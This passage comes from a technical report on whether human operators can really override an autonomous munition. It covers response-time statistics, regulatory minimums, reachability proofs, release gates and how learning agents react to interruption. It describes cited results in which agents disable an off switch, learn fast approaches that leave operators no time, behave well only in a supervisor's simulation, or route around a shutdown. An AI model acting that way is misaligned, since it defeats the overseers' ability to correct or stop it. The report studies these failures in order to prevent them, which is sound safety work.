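The lognormal curve also comes from this field. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory found that it fitted recorded completion times better than three other distributions, and the NRC recommends it for modelling how long people take. The laboratory's data gave a spread of 0.28 for actions inside the control room, and the NRC cautions that the spread may be larger elsewhere. If the spread were 0.28 instead of 0.4, the munition's operator would act in time in 68% of attacks with 6 seconds of warning, but in only 0.2% with 3 seconds. A smaller spread raises the chance of acting in time when the typical response is fast enough and lowers it when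 the typical response is too slow. However, actions in a nuclear plant can take many minutes, so the spread and the shape of the curve may not apply to a person with five seconds.

Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*, warn that a single figure for the time required can hide the risk from differences between crews and conditions. The median slack of 0.6 seconds hides this risk.

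### One operator, several munitions

Suppose two munitions select two ambulances at the same moment, each with 6.0 seconds of warning, and the operator has to deal with them in turn. Two median responses take 8.8 seconds, but the operator has only 5.0. If the two response times are independent, the chance of finishing both in time is about 2%, before allowing for the link or for recognition errors. The operator may well save one ambulance, but would need about 10 seconds of warning to have an even chance of acting on both in time.

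The NRC's guide describes the same dependency in reactors, where a crew that is slow to complete one action has less time for the next. The problem quickly gets worse with more munitions. An operator judging forty simultaneous attacks one by one would need about 190 seconds.

Attacks can compete for the operator's attention even if they do not start at the same time. Suppose that each munition displays a box at random, once every five minutes on average. With ten munitions, the chance that a new box appears while the operator is still dealing with the last one is about 15%. With twenty, it is about 27%. If the new box marks a second ambulance, some of its warning time will have passed before the operator looks at it. A success rate from a trial with one operator and one munition is therefore weak evidence of how well the same operator would do with twenty.

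A control that halts every munition at once would avoid the queue, but it would also call off correct attacks, which gives the operator a reason to hesitate. The software could instead block a second attack until the operator has finished with the first. This would slow the weapon, but each warning would begin when the operator is free to respond to it.

### When training sets the warning time

The example so far uses the same warning time, 6.0 seconds, for every attack. A learned planner's warning time varies from scene to scene, so it is a distribution too.

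Suppose a manufacturer retrains the planner, and the new version gives 8.0 seconds of warning in four attacks out of five and 2.5 seconds in the fifth. The update looks like an improvement on both averages, because the average warning rises from 6.0 to 6.9 seconds and the average chance of acting in time rises from 63% to 70%.

But the operator needs the override only when the planner has chosen the wrong target, and these mistakes may cluster in scenes that give short warnings. A vehicle half hidden by trees, for example, is harder to identify and may also come into view late. In the 2.5-second group, the chance of stopping a mistaken attack in time is only 0.4%. If half of all mistaken attacks fall in that group, the overall chance drops to 44%. The retrained planner is less safe than the old one, but this can't be seen from its average warning time.

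According to the NRC's guide for reactors, analysts who cannot estimate a range for the time available may use a single value, but they will then underestimate the chance of failure. For a learned planner, engineers would have to record the warning time in each kind of scene, particularly those where the planner makes mistakes, and report the shortest few per cent of these times alongside the average.

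### Measures from cyber defence

The published measure closest to override success probability comes from computer network defence, where software can isolate a server or revoke passwords without asking anyone. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) defines intervention probability as the chance that a qualified person overrides the software within a set time budget, given how much authority the software has at that moment. The paper proposes estimating this probability from records of how fast staff acknowledged alerts, whether the override channel was available, and who was on call.

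To pass under the scheme, a system must have a 95th-percentile override latency within the budget, so at least 95 in 100 overrides have to be fast enough. The munition would fail because its 95th-percentile latency is 9.5 seconds and its budget is 6.0, even though its median override takes 5.4 seconds in total. The scheme also names an "override viability score", without explaining how to compute it, and requires regular rehearsals through more than one channel. These rehearsals are part of one of seven conditions that must all hold, so excellent record-keeping cannot make up for a failed override drill.

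A latency figure can still make a system look better than it is. An operator who never notices an error sends no command, so there is no delay to record, and a crew could pass the 95% test while missing most errors. The intervention probability avoids this problem only if analysts count the overrides that should have happened but did not.

Nobody has tried the scheme on a working system, but Kang and colleagues apply it to two invented incidents. In one, the software misclassifies an approved file transfer as an attack and cuts off an important server. The override and recovery checks both pass, yet customers lose the service, because nobody had given the software information about the transfer. In the other, the software locks out an organisation's legitimate users after a clock fault and alerts a person only afterwards, which fails the override check. An administrator can usually restore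 a server or an account. The scheme relies heavily on such reversals, which are not possible when an action causes an explosion.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) offers a simpler measure for software security, which divides the time available for a decision by the time a competent person needs to review it. If the ratio is below 1, approving each action is impossible, and the organisation must either let the software act within preset limits or not automate the task. More than a third of the munition operator's responses are late, yet the ratio is about 1.1 (5.0 seconds available and 4.4 needed), which looks acceptable. Ghanem's suggested check misses the slow responses because it compares the median review time with the time available.

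Another of Ghanem's indicators, the number of deliberately planted faults that reviewers catch, is more useful here. Testers in a weapon trial could use the same method to measure the recognition rate that the example assumes. Ghanem also recommends using drills to time how long a halt takes. He notes that physical systems, where people often cannot undo an action, would need separate treatment.

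### Whether a weighted score can hide a missing abort

Some proposals add up scores for different aspects of control. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) score state-run cyber weapons from 0 to 1 on five dimensions, weighted as follows: understanding the system (0.25), predicting its targets (0.25), overriding it (0.30), time to intervene (0.10), and auditing it afterwards (0.10). For override, 0 means there is no way to abort, 0.5 means the abort depends on a channel that may be unavailable, and 1 means a designated operator can abort at any moment.

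The pass mark rises with π, the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian:

pass mark = 0.70 × π + 0.30 × (1 − 1/R)

R is the smallest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm, which the paper sets at 15 for illustration. The pass mark is then 0.875 when π is 0.85, and 0.98 when the targets are wholly civilian.

The following table tests the sum with three imaginary weapons, each with perfect marks on every dimension except the one named.

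| Weakness | Total score | Passes at 0.875? |
|---|---|---|
| No way to abort (override 0) | 0.70 | No |
| Unreliable abort (override 0.60) | 0.88 | Yes |
| No time to intervene (time 0) | 0.90 | Yes |

At this pass mark, a weapon with no abort path fails however well it scores elsewhere. If the targets are less likely to be civilian, the pass mark is lower and such a weapon can pass. When π is 0.5, for example, the pass mark is 0.63, and a weapon that nobody can abort passes with a score of 0.70. All three fail when the pass mark is 0.98.

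The last row of the table matters most for the munition. Its stop control is always available, so it gets full marks for override, but the attack becomes visible and irreversible at the same instant, so nobody can use the control. The munition still passes comfortably, but if the marks were multiplied, as in the override success probability, its zero for time would make the result zero.

Nayak and colleagues acknowledge the problem of an unreliable abort in a footnote, and conclude that assessors must check each dimension against its own minimum as well as checking the total. Checking the minimums would catch all three weapons. The total then adds little to deciding whether an override works, though it may still help to rank systems that pass.

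Scores near the pass mark also depend on who assigns them. The paper gives a hypothetical well-governed defensive system 0.91. Three separate runs of a language model, using the same scoring guide, gave it between 0.80 and 0.82, which is below the pass mark. The eleven real cyber operations in the paper fail on every set of scores, so the method is better at identifying very poor control than at certifying good control.

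### The five-second proposal

A legislator might prefer a minimum delay, because anyone can check it by timing it. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that the US Congress pass a law requiring at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack.

The five-second figure comes from several kinds of evidence. In studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars, people with less than about three seconds could not gain even a basic understanding of the situation, and their understanding kept improving until about seven seconds. Five seconds is in the middle of that range. For an upper limit, the group cites research on identifying friendly and enemy forces, in which ten-second delays in position updates made identification worse. This is weaker support than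 it looks because the delays made the information out of date. An operator who waits while watching live video still has current information.

The proposal exempts systems that shoot down incoming projectiles, such as the Trophy system on armoured vehicles, which has only milliseconds to act. Commanders could waive the minimum for other missions. The full report by Americans for Responsible Innovation, from April 2026, adds that commanders would have to notify Congress when they did.

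For the invented munition, five seconds of warning gives a person a 41% chance of acting in time and a 26% chance of overriding successfully. These figures depend on the values chosen, but the group's historical example is also discouraging. In 2003, the operator of a Patriot battery had less than ten seconds to prevent it from shooting down a British Tornado aircraft, but did not stop it. The group accepts that its rule might not have changed the outcome.

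The full report also argues that the minimum delay would make semi-autonomous operation the default. A delay alone would not do this, because a munition that waits five seconds and then attacks unless somebody objects is still autonomous under the Pentagon's directive. The law would also have to prohibit the munition from attacking unless somebody approves.

### The ten-second rule for cars

Road regulators adopted a longer interval for a different purpose. *UN Regulation No. 157*, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed while the driver does something else. When the driver must take over, the system issues a transition demand. If the driver does not respond, the car stops itself, but it must normally wait at least ten seconds after the demand before it begins that manoeuvre. It may begin at once if there is a severe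 fault.

Ten seconds would give the munition's operator a 96% chance of acting in time, but the rest of the car's design matters more than that number. The car keeps driving during the ten seconds and slows to a stop if the driver is asleep, whereas a supervised munition attacks if its operator is asleep. The UNECE regulation also reduces the time the driver needs to respond by requiring the car to suspend whatever the driver is watching on its built-in screens as soon as it issues the demand. A weapon's display could clear away an operator's other tasks in the same way.

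A fixed number of seconds can also mean something different when the machine changes. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) records an amendment, adopted in 2022, that raised the maximum speed for these systems from 60 to 130 km/h. At the maximum speed, a car now covers about 360 metres in ten seconds, up from about 170.

The UN's vehicle-standards forum approved broader rules for automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* summarises the rules as requiring a car that relies on a person as its backup to confirm that this person is ready before handing over control, and to bring itself to a safe state if nobody responds. The readiness check accounts for differences between drivers that a time limit cannot, since two drivers given the same ten seconds may be in very different states when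 that time begins.

### Objections to a fixed minimum

Military critics will object that a compulsory pause could get people killed if an opponent's weapons attack at machine speed. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that US forces already tolerate delays from slow computers and poor communications, and that even fast air-defence systems such as Aegis and Patriot leave their supervisors a few seconds. But it describes those windows as "low single-digit seconds", which may be shorter than the five it proposes, so such systems might need the waiver routinely. A better reply is that a longer warning does not always delay the attack, because the munition could display its intended target while still flying towards it, and the operator could think during the approach. However, operators would see more boxes around vehicles that the munition never attacks, and may begin to ignore the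 boxes.

A legal minimum could also give false assurance. A manufacturer might advertise "five seconds of human control" for a weapon whose operator has a blurred picture and nine other munitions to watch. The group partly agrees, saying that time is necessary but not sufficient without training, a good display and commanders who expect their crews to question the machine. It argues that these other measures cannot work if the operator has too little time to think. The calculation supports both positions. With 3 seconds of warning, an operator with perfect recognition and a perfect link would still have only a 2% chance of overriding in time. With 10 seconds, recognition errors and link problems account for nearly all failures.

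The hardest objection is that no single number suits both a ship under missile attack and an operator searching a crowded street. The group answers that its rule sets a minimum, which services can raise when civilians are nearby, and that exemptions and waivers cover cases that need a fast response. But with enough waivers, the minimum would protect people mainly when commanders had time to spare anyway.

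Regulators could instead set the probability that operators act in time and calculate the warning time needed to achieve it. If they required operators to act in time in 95% of mistaken attacks, the hypothetical munition would need 9.5 seconds of warning, and a version with a clearer display might need only 7. A weapon that could not reach 95% would need an open exemption, with its actual probability on record. The drawback is that measuring this probability requires trials with real crews and new measurements after each change to the planner. A five-second delay is much easier to enforce, because engineers can impose it from outside the planner.

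## Mathematical guarantees that an override will still work

Engineers can measure the override success probability in the scenes they test, but a learned planner will also encounter untested scenes. A proof can cover those too, if it concerns something simpler than camera images. Whether the munition can still turn away from the ambulance depends on a few quantities, such as distance, speed and heading. A state is one combination of their values. For each state, engineers can work out whether an override started in that state would still prevent the harm. The recoverable set contains every state in which it would.

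### Working backwards from the commit point

Suppose the munition is closing on the ambulance at a steady 50 m/s and needs 100 m to turn away, so the commit point is 100 m from the ambulance. In the earlier example, the whole override chain took a typical operator 5.4 seconds. The munition covers 270 m in that time, so the chain has to begin, with the box appearing on the screen, at a distance of at least

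5.4 s × 50 m/s + 100 m = 370 m

A box that appears at 300 m leaves only 4.0 seconds to respond. Even at 370 m, half of all responses would be too late. Allowing 9.5 seconds, which is enough for 95% of responses, raises the limit to 575 m.

When speed and heading can change, engineers use backward reachability. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, explains that a backward reachable set contains every state from which a system might reach a given outcome. Here the outcome is the munition hitting the ambulance. A computer lists the states in which that happens, then works backward in time, perhaps a tenth of a second per step. At each step it adds every state from which even the hardest turn leads to a state already on the list. When the list stops growing, it contains every state in which it is too late to turn away, and its boundary gives the commit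 point for every speed and heading.

The computer then steps back through another 5.4 seconds, during which the operator is still reacting and the planner still controls the munition. It therefore adds to the list every state from which the planner could bring the munition past the commit point before the command takes effect. The states not on the list are the recoverable set.

This last stage depends on what the planner might do. Suppose the munition can accelerate at 5 m/s² up to 70 m/s. It could then cover 338 m during the override chain and would need about 196 m to turn, because turning distance grows with the square of speed if the sideways acceleration stays the same. Engineers who know nothing about the planner would therefore have to make the box appear at 534 m. If they could prove that the planner never accelerates on its approach, they could use 370 m, which is 164 m less.

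Exact calculations quickly become too large to carry out. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that controls machines, notes that the computation needed for the standard grid-based method grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. With 100 values for each quantity, two quantities give 10,000 states and six give a trillion. Fully describing a small drone's motion can take twelve quantities.

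Engineers therefore approximate the set of states in which it is too late to override. If they overestimate it, the munition gives up some attacks it could have made safely, but if they underestimate it, the operator may believe there is still time to intervene when there is not. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, developed ways to compute both kinds of estimate for machines controlled by neural networks. They write that researchers have studied backward reachability for such machines far less than forward reachability, partly because the known techniques scale poorly.

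### Proving that the planner leaves enough time

One strategy is to prove that the trained network keeps the munition inside the recoverable set until the box has appeared. A verification tool takes a range of inputs, such as every distance from 400 to 500 m and every speed from 45 to 50 m/s, and calculates a range that is certain to contain all the network's outputs. If every output in that range is acceptable, the property holds for all the inputs, including untested ones. The calculated range is usually wider than the true range because the tool simplifies each layer of the network. If the calculated range includes an unacceptable output, the tool splits the inputs into smaller ranges and tries again. It continues until it has a proof, finds a real counterexample or runs out of time.

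Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. Eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The competition mostly tests networks in isolation. In a companion event, the network controls a simulated machine, and each decision affects the network's next input (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). The table gives results from both.

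| Problem | Network | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turn advice to avoid aircraft collisions (ACAS Xu) | 300 neurons, 5 inputs | Three tools answered all 186 questions |
| Staying inside a safe set, for simple control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, 2 to 6 state variables | Three tools answered all 12 questions |
| Image recognition (VGG-16) | 138 million parameters | One tool answered all 18 questions |
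| Quadcopter reaching and holding a height | 3 layers of 64 neurons, 12 state variables | The tool CORA proved it for 5 seconds of flight |
| Spacecraft docking at a safe speed | 2 layers of 256 neurons, 4 state variables | CORA could not settle it for 40 seconds |

Verification of the collision-avoidance networks has become much faster. Some checks originally took days or never finished, whereas the 2026 time limit was 116 seconds each. The tools proved 139 of the 186 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. The safe-set problems are the closest to the override question, because they test whether a system that starts inside the set always stays there. The tools proved six of these properties and refuted six.

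Tools can handle 138 million parameters in one problem and fail with a few hundred neurons in another because difficulty also depends on how many decisions the proof covers and how widely the starting conditions vary. Each image-recognition question concerns one decision about small changes to one picture. The docking controller makes 40 decisions in a row, from a wide range of starting positions. CORA slightly overestimates where the spacecraft could be after each decision and starts the next step from that overestimate, so the errors build up. Simulated flights looked stable, but the calculated set of possible positions "explodes over time", as Sasaki and colleagues put it. A planner that circles for an hour makes far more than 40 decisions, though a proof might cover only its final approach.

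Network size also matters because neural-network verification is NP-complete, and the work can grow exponentially with the number of neurons in the worst case. Training can make a network easier to verify. CORA needed 412 seconds to verify a navigation controller trained in the standard way, but 2.3 seconds for one trained to withstand uncertainty about its position. Even so, when researchers ran the leading tool on 60,000 questions about image classifiers trained to be verifiable, it failed to answer about 5% of them within 1,000 seconds each.

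The tools can also be wrong. In the 2026 competition, organisers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is to require tools to output proofs that separate software could check.

A planner that uses a camera is harder to verify, and faster computers will not solve the problem, because engineers cannot fully specify what the camera might see. They can specify every image that differs slightly from a given one, but nobody has a formula for every image of an ambulance half hidden by trees. One competition problem, about an aircraft that taxis by camera, avoids this by replacing the camera with a second network that generates runway images from four numbers. Nine tools answered all 60 questions, but their proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce, which may not include everything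 a real camera would see.

Some proofs also depend on how a person responds. In another problem that Sasaki and colleagues describe, networks advise a pilot each second whether to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. CORA proved that the aircraft would stay apart for two of four starting descent rates if the pilot always responded with moderate acceleration. With the same networks, it could prove this for only one rate if the pilot gave the worst response the rules allowed.

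### Leaving the planner unproved

Another strategy, run-time assurance, treats the planner as a black box and proves the correctness of a small component around it. A monitor checks each command from the planner against a limit and substitutes a safe action when the limit is near. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces the idea to the Simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance controller with a verified one that can take over. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, consider run-time assurance the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers. The black box can also be a person. A system on F-16 fighters monitors the pilot's flying and, just before a crash into the ground becomes unavoidable, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

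*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes one version, model predictive shielding, in which a backup controller takes over whenever the monitor cannot certify that the aircraft would still be recoverable after the planner's next action. An alarm alone would not be enough, because run-time assurance needs both a backup and a rule for switching to it, as another survey, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), points out.

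A control barrier function turns the edge of the recoverable set into a rule for every command. Engineers define a number h that is positive inside the set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For a vehicle that the munition has not yet shown to its operator, h could be the distance minus 370 m. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, give the condition that each command must meet:

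ḣ ≥ −α(h)

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is a function that increases with h and is zero when h is zero. This means h may fall quickly while the munition is far from the edge, must fall more slowly as it gets nearer, and may not fall at all once it is there. If α multiplies h by 0.5 per second, the munition may approach at up to 50 m/s when it is 470 m away and at up to 25 m/s when it is 420 m away. At 370 m it must stop approaching, but it could circle at that distance. Once the box appears, the filter lifts this limit. The typical operator then has the 5.4 seconds they need, provided the filter also caps the speed at 50 m/s.

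A safety filter applies the condition by choosing the permitted command closest to the one the planner proposed. It changes nothing far from the edge of the safe set, so the planner can behave there in ways no engineer foresaw. Molnar and colleagues prove that any sufficiently smooth controller keeps the system safe if it meets the condition throughout the set.

Distance alone does not work as h for aircraft, because their controls change acceleration and rotation, which affect distance only later. Molnar and colleagues compare three ways of building a suitable function and test them in simulation. They warn that capping the commands at what the aircraft can do removes the formal guarantee, because the condition may require a tighter turn than the aircraft can make.

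Computers add delays too. *Physical AI* notes that a guarantee for continuous time does not automatically hold for a filter that runs at intervals or receives old data. If the filter checks ten times a second and its position data are 0.3 seconds old, the munition can travel 20 m before the filter reacts. The limit should then be raised from 370 m to at least 390 m.

### A gate that counts the seconds

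A release gate is simpler than a filter because it does not have to steer. It is a component outside the planner, without whose permission the weapon cannot fire. For the circling munition, the gate could open only if three conditions hold:

- The operator's console confirms that the box has marked this same vehicle for 9.5 seconds without interruption.
- The radio link has delivered a fresh signal within the last second.
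- The operator has not pressed stop.

Until the gate opens, the warhead stays unarmed and the munition may not pass the commit point. If it reaches the commit point with the gate shut, a fixed manoeuvre turns it away.

The gate lets engineers prove that the operator gets 9.5 seconds without predicting how the network will behave in every possible scene. They have to check a timer, three yes-or-no conditions and the wiring. The conditions have eight combinations, so engineers can test them all and confirm that only one opens the gate. They must also show that no other route leads to the fuse, and that the turning manoeuvre works from every state in which the gate might need it. The proof doesn't depend on why the planner chose the vehicle, so the manufacturer could retrain the planner without repeating the proof, as long as the gate, the display and the aircraft stayed the same.

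The signal that starts the timer should come from the console. If the timer starts when the planner sends the box, a slow radio link uses up part of the 9.5 seconds before the operator sees anything. The planner should also be unable to move the box to another vehicle without restarting the timer.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, prove a general version of the claim about routes. In their robot design, every request from the planning software passes through two checks before it reaches the motors. They prove that no request can bypass the checks if the motors accept commands by no other route. The proof takes a few lines, and nearly all the difficulty is in making a real machine meet that condition. An audit of 240,000 decisions in simulation found no bypass.

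A gate that nothing can bypass may still have the wrong rules. In 1,000 simulated trials, the same design stopped 490 unauthorised actions but let 17 through, because its rules missed some violations that depended on the circumstances. Qin and colleagues also acknowledge that their checks fit poorly with planners that turn camera images directly into continuous movements, since these planners make no separate requests that a gate could refuse. This is less of a problem for weapons, because arming a warhead is a single event even if the steering is continuous.

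### Time without judgement

The gate can guarantee that an operator has 9.5 seconds, but not that the operator will recognise an ambulance in that time. In the earlier example, the gate raises the share of mistaken attacks that operators stop from 39% to about 60%. Another 10% fail harmlessly because the link is down and the gate stays shut, which brings the total prevented to 70%. This is a large improvement from a very simple component. But in 27% of mistaken attacks, the link works, the gate opens correctly and the ambulance is destroyed because the operator took it for a legitimate target.

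Qin and colleagues' test of human approval has the same limit. They simulated a robot that worked near people and needed a person's permission for its riskier actions. The robot carried out none of the unapproved high-risk actions when the approval gate was in place, and all of them when it was removed. But no people took part, and the software drew the approvals uniformly at random. The test shows that the gate blocks actions without approval, but Qin and colleagues say that it does not evaluate human judgement. If a weapon's approvals were random and half of them were "yes", half of all mistaken attacks would go ahead even if the gate worked perfectly.

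To improve the decision, a gate could require the operator to name the type of vehicle or get a second person's agreement. Engineers could prove that the weapon never fires without these inputs, but they would need experiments with people to find out whether the inputs are correct.

### When the assumptions are wrong

Every proof so far concerns a model of the munition and its surroundings. With a tailwind of 10 m/s, the munition closes at 60 m/s and covers 324 m during the override chain instead of 270 m. A box that appears at 370 m then appears too late for the typical operator to override, even though the proof is correct. Engineers can include winds up to some limit, but each allowance increases the distance required, and the proof still does not cover winds above the limit.

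Sensor errors have a similar effect. If the filter places the ambulance at 420 m when it is actually at 350 m, the filter will permit an approach that has already left the recoverable set. The danger is greatest when the planner and its safeguard use the same sensor. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that a filter using the same corrupted camera images as the planner can fail along with it. A separate range finder would help, though smoke or jamming might affect both sensors. The three-condition gate's timer relies less on the camera, but the gate still needs an accurate distance to determine when to turn the munition away.

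Targets also move. An ambulance driving towards the munition at 20 m/s raises the closing speed to 70 m/s and the distance covered in 5.4 seconds to 378 m. Sasaki and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their aircraft-advice problem by assuming that the other aircraft keeps a constant horizontal course. A weapon's designers could instead assume the worst movement a vehicle can make, but this would increase the distance. It would also still not account for other people nearby. If the box has marked an army truck for 9.5 seconds and an ambulance then pulls up beside it, the gate is already open and the operator may have less than a second to react to the ambulance.

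Some states have no safe way to stop. A munition that is low on fuel over a town may be able to miss the ambulance only by falling on a house. This would count as a success in a proof whose definition of harm covers only the ambulance. If engineers include the house, they may find that the recoverable set contains no states in that part of the town. Knowing this before launch lets the operator keep the search area away from it. After launch, keeping the gate shut prevents the warhead from arming but does not keep the aircraft in the air. In Qin and colleagues' simulation, the robot returned to an earlier safe state in only 53% of its attempts, partly because some of its actions had no reversible state.

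### Groups that find another route

A gate blocks only the actions that pass through it, and a group of machines may develop ways around it after engineers have finished the proof. Han and Boyle (2026) examine this in *From Emergence to Reversibility* with an imagined delivery network in which software planners issue routes, checkers verify them and dispatchers send out vehicles. A supervisor can close a region by withholding its routes. Over time, the checkers learn to keep old routes for reuse, while repair agents learn to restore broken communications. Deliveries speed up and every agent stays within its permissions. But when the supervisor next closes a region, vehicles keep going there on saved routes. Han and Boyle call such a control "operable but ineffective".

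Their requirement is that at least one authorised intervention must remain feasible at every step of the system's growth. An intervention J is feasible if

risk(J) ≤ ε and service(J) ≥ u

Risk is the worst-case probability that the forbidden effect still happens within a fixed period, and service is the useful work that continues. The supervisor sets the maximum risk ε and the minimum level of service u. Shutting everything down keeps risk within any ε but provides no service, so an emergency stop alone does not satisfy the requirement if u is above zero.

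The particular intervention may change. Before saved routes make withholding useless, the supervisor could install a gate that blocks the dispatch of any vehicle without a current authorisation for its region. Han and Boyle argue that engineers should test the new control, and carry over any restriction already in force, before they retire the old one. The same could apply to munitions whose operator stops attacks by withholding target coordinates. If an update lets the munitions share coordinates to cope with jamming, the operator can no longer stop an attack by withholding coordinates, but a gate on each warhead still could.

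Han and Boyle also distinguish between whether an intervention works and whether the records justify relying on it. If one dispatcher has passed its authority to another and nobody logged the transfer, the gate may still stop every vehicle, but the supervisor has no grounds for relying on it. They propose a record for each control that lists its assumptions and the changes that should trigger a new check, such as adding a communications relay.

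The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. Its definition of risk covers only adaptations declared in advance, so the guarantee does not cover a route that nobody imagined. Han and Boyle accept that a gate is easy to add once the bypass is known, and that the hard part is identifying the bypass in advance.

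## How a system that learns responds to being overridden

Fixed software responds to the hundredth stop command as it did to the first, but a learned planner may respond differently. Training adjusts the planner to raise its score, and any override during training affects that score. Overrides can therefore change what the planner learns to do, including how often it gets into situations where people stop it.

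Suppose the munition's planner can approach a target slowly, with 10 seconds of warning, or quickly, with 3 seconds. In the earlier calculation, operators stopped 61% of mistaken attacks with the longer warning and 2% with the shorter one. Suppose also that one training attack in five is mistaken, and that the score gives 1 point for any hit and 0 for an aborted attack, because the scoring software can't tell an ambulance from an army truck either. The average scores are then:

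slow approach: 1 − 0.2 × 0.61 = 0.88

fast approach: 1 − 0.2 × 0.02 = 1.00 (rounded)

Training will therefore favour the fast approach, even though the score gives no points for speed.

The result reverses if the score deducts a point for hitting the ambulance. The slow approach then averages 0.72 and the fast one 0.60, because an abort now avoids the deduction. Overrides push training in the wrong direction when the score does not match the operator's judgment of what counts as a mistake.

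### The robot that stays indoors

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper by Orseau and Armstrong from Google DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives a simpler example. A robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains on half of its trips outside, and a person then shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it gets no reward. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot learns to stay inside and neglects the more valuable job. This happens whenever people stop more than 40% of its trips outside.

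The training records would show fewer and fewer overrides, but only because the robot had learned to avoid the place where people stopped it. An inspector might wrongly conclude that it was making fewer mistakes.

Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an override as a temporary replacement of the robot's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. The chance that the robot takes a given action becomes:

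θ × I × (chance under the forced policy) + (1 − θ × I) × (chance under its own policy)

I is the chance that the current situation calls for an interruption, for example because someone has pressed the button. θ is the chance that the interruption then takes effect. A policy is safely interruptible if, for any choice of I and any forced behaviour, θ can rise towards 1 during training while the robot's own policy still becomes as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions. After enough training, a robot with such a policy acts as though nobody will interrupt it again.

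### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of learning by trial and error. Both keep an estimate, Q, of how much each action is worth in each situation. After an action earns a reward r, they update its estimate:

Q-learning: new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (r + γ × highest Q available next)

Sarsa: new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (r + γ × Q of the action taken next)

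Here α sets how fast the estimate changes, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Once the warehouse robot is outside, it can carry a box, worth 1, or stand still, worth 0. The shutdown forces it to stand still half the time. If we ignore the discount γ, Q-learning gives going outside a value of 1, because its update always uses the best next action, even when a person prevents that action. Sarsa uses the actions that follow, whose rewards average 0.5, so the Sarsa robot stays inside. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by drawing the next action in the update from the robot's own policy, even when an interruption forces a different one.

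The result for Q-learning also depends on how the software records an override. If it records that the robot stood still and earned nothing, the estimate for carrying boxes remains 1. If it records that the robot tried to carry a box and earned nothing, that estimate falls to 0.5, and the Q-learning robot stays inside too. An inspector would have to read the training code to find out which of these the software records.

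The proof also requires that stop commands sometimes fail during training. The robot has to keep trying every action in every situation, so θ can approach 1 only gradually. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, θ = 1 − 1/ln(t) after t steps, and the robot still ignores about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. Developers can accept that failure rate in a simulator but hardly when testing a live munition.

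Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the score is correct. If the score wrongly rewards attacking ambulances, a safely interruptible planner will keep trying to attack them no matter how often operators stop it, because it learns nothing from their corrections.

### Passing the check in simulation

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether developers could make every learning method safely interruptible. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) compared four methods in small simulated worlds. One was a version of Sarsa with essentially the same repair that Orseau and Armstrong had proposed. Another, evolution strategies, varies whole policies and favours those with the highest total score.

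In one world, a supervisor could stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disabled an off switch. In another, the agent could exploit a flaw in the scoring. Before the real task, the supervisor simulated the agent's policy, and it stopped the real task if the agent exploited the flaw in the simulation.

| Method | Off switch | Flawed score |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Left it alone | Exploited the flaw in simulation, so the supervisor stopped it |
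| Repaired Sarsa | Left it alone | Same as Q-learning |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Disabled it | Chose the simulated task, where nobody intervened |
| Evolution strategies | Disabled it | Behaved well in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality |

The results in the last column were the same in all 100 training runs. Evolution strategies earned the highest score. It was also the most dangerous, because its policy passed the supervisor's check. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and repaired Sarsa may be preferable despite their low scores, because the supervisor can see from their failures that the scoring is flawed.

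Ignoring overrides also has a drawback. In a third test environment, an agent could drink whisky that made many of its later movements random. Agents trained with the two methods that led them to leave the off switch alone also drank the whisky, because they ignored anything that altered their chosen actions. A planner trained in the same way might ignore damage to its own steering.

### The off-switch game

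A machine can also learn from an override that its plan is bad. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to serve a person but is uncertain what the person wants. The robot can act at once, bypassing the off switch; propose the action and wait, leaving the person free to stop it; or switch itself off, which has a value of 0. It chooses the option with the highest expected value.

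Suppose destroying an army truck is worth 1 and destroying an ambulance is worth −3. If the software estimates an 80% chance that the target is a truck, attacking at once is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. Waiting for an operator who never errs is worth 0.8, because the operator allows attacks on trucks and stops attacks on ambulances. The robot therefore gains 0.6 by leaving the switch usable. The table also includes an operator who is right 90% of the time.

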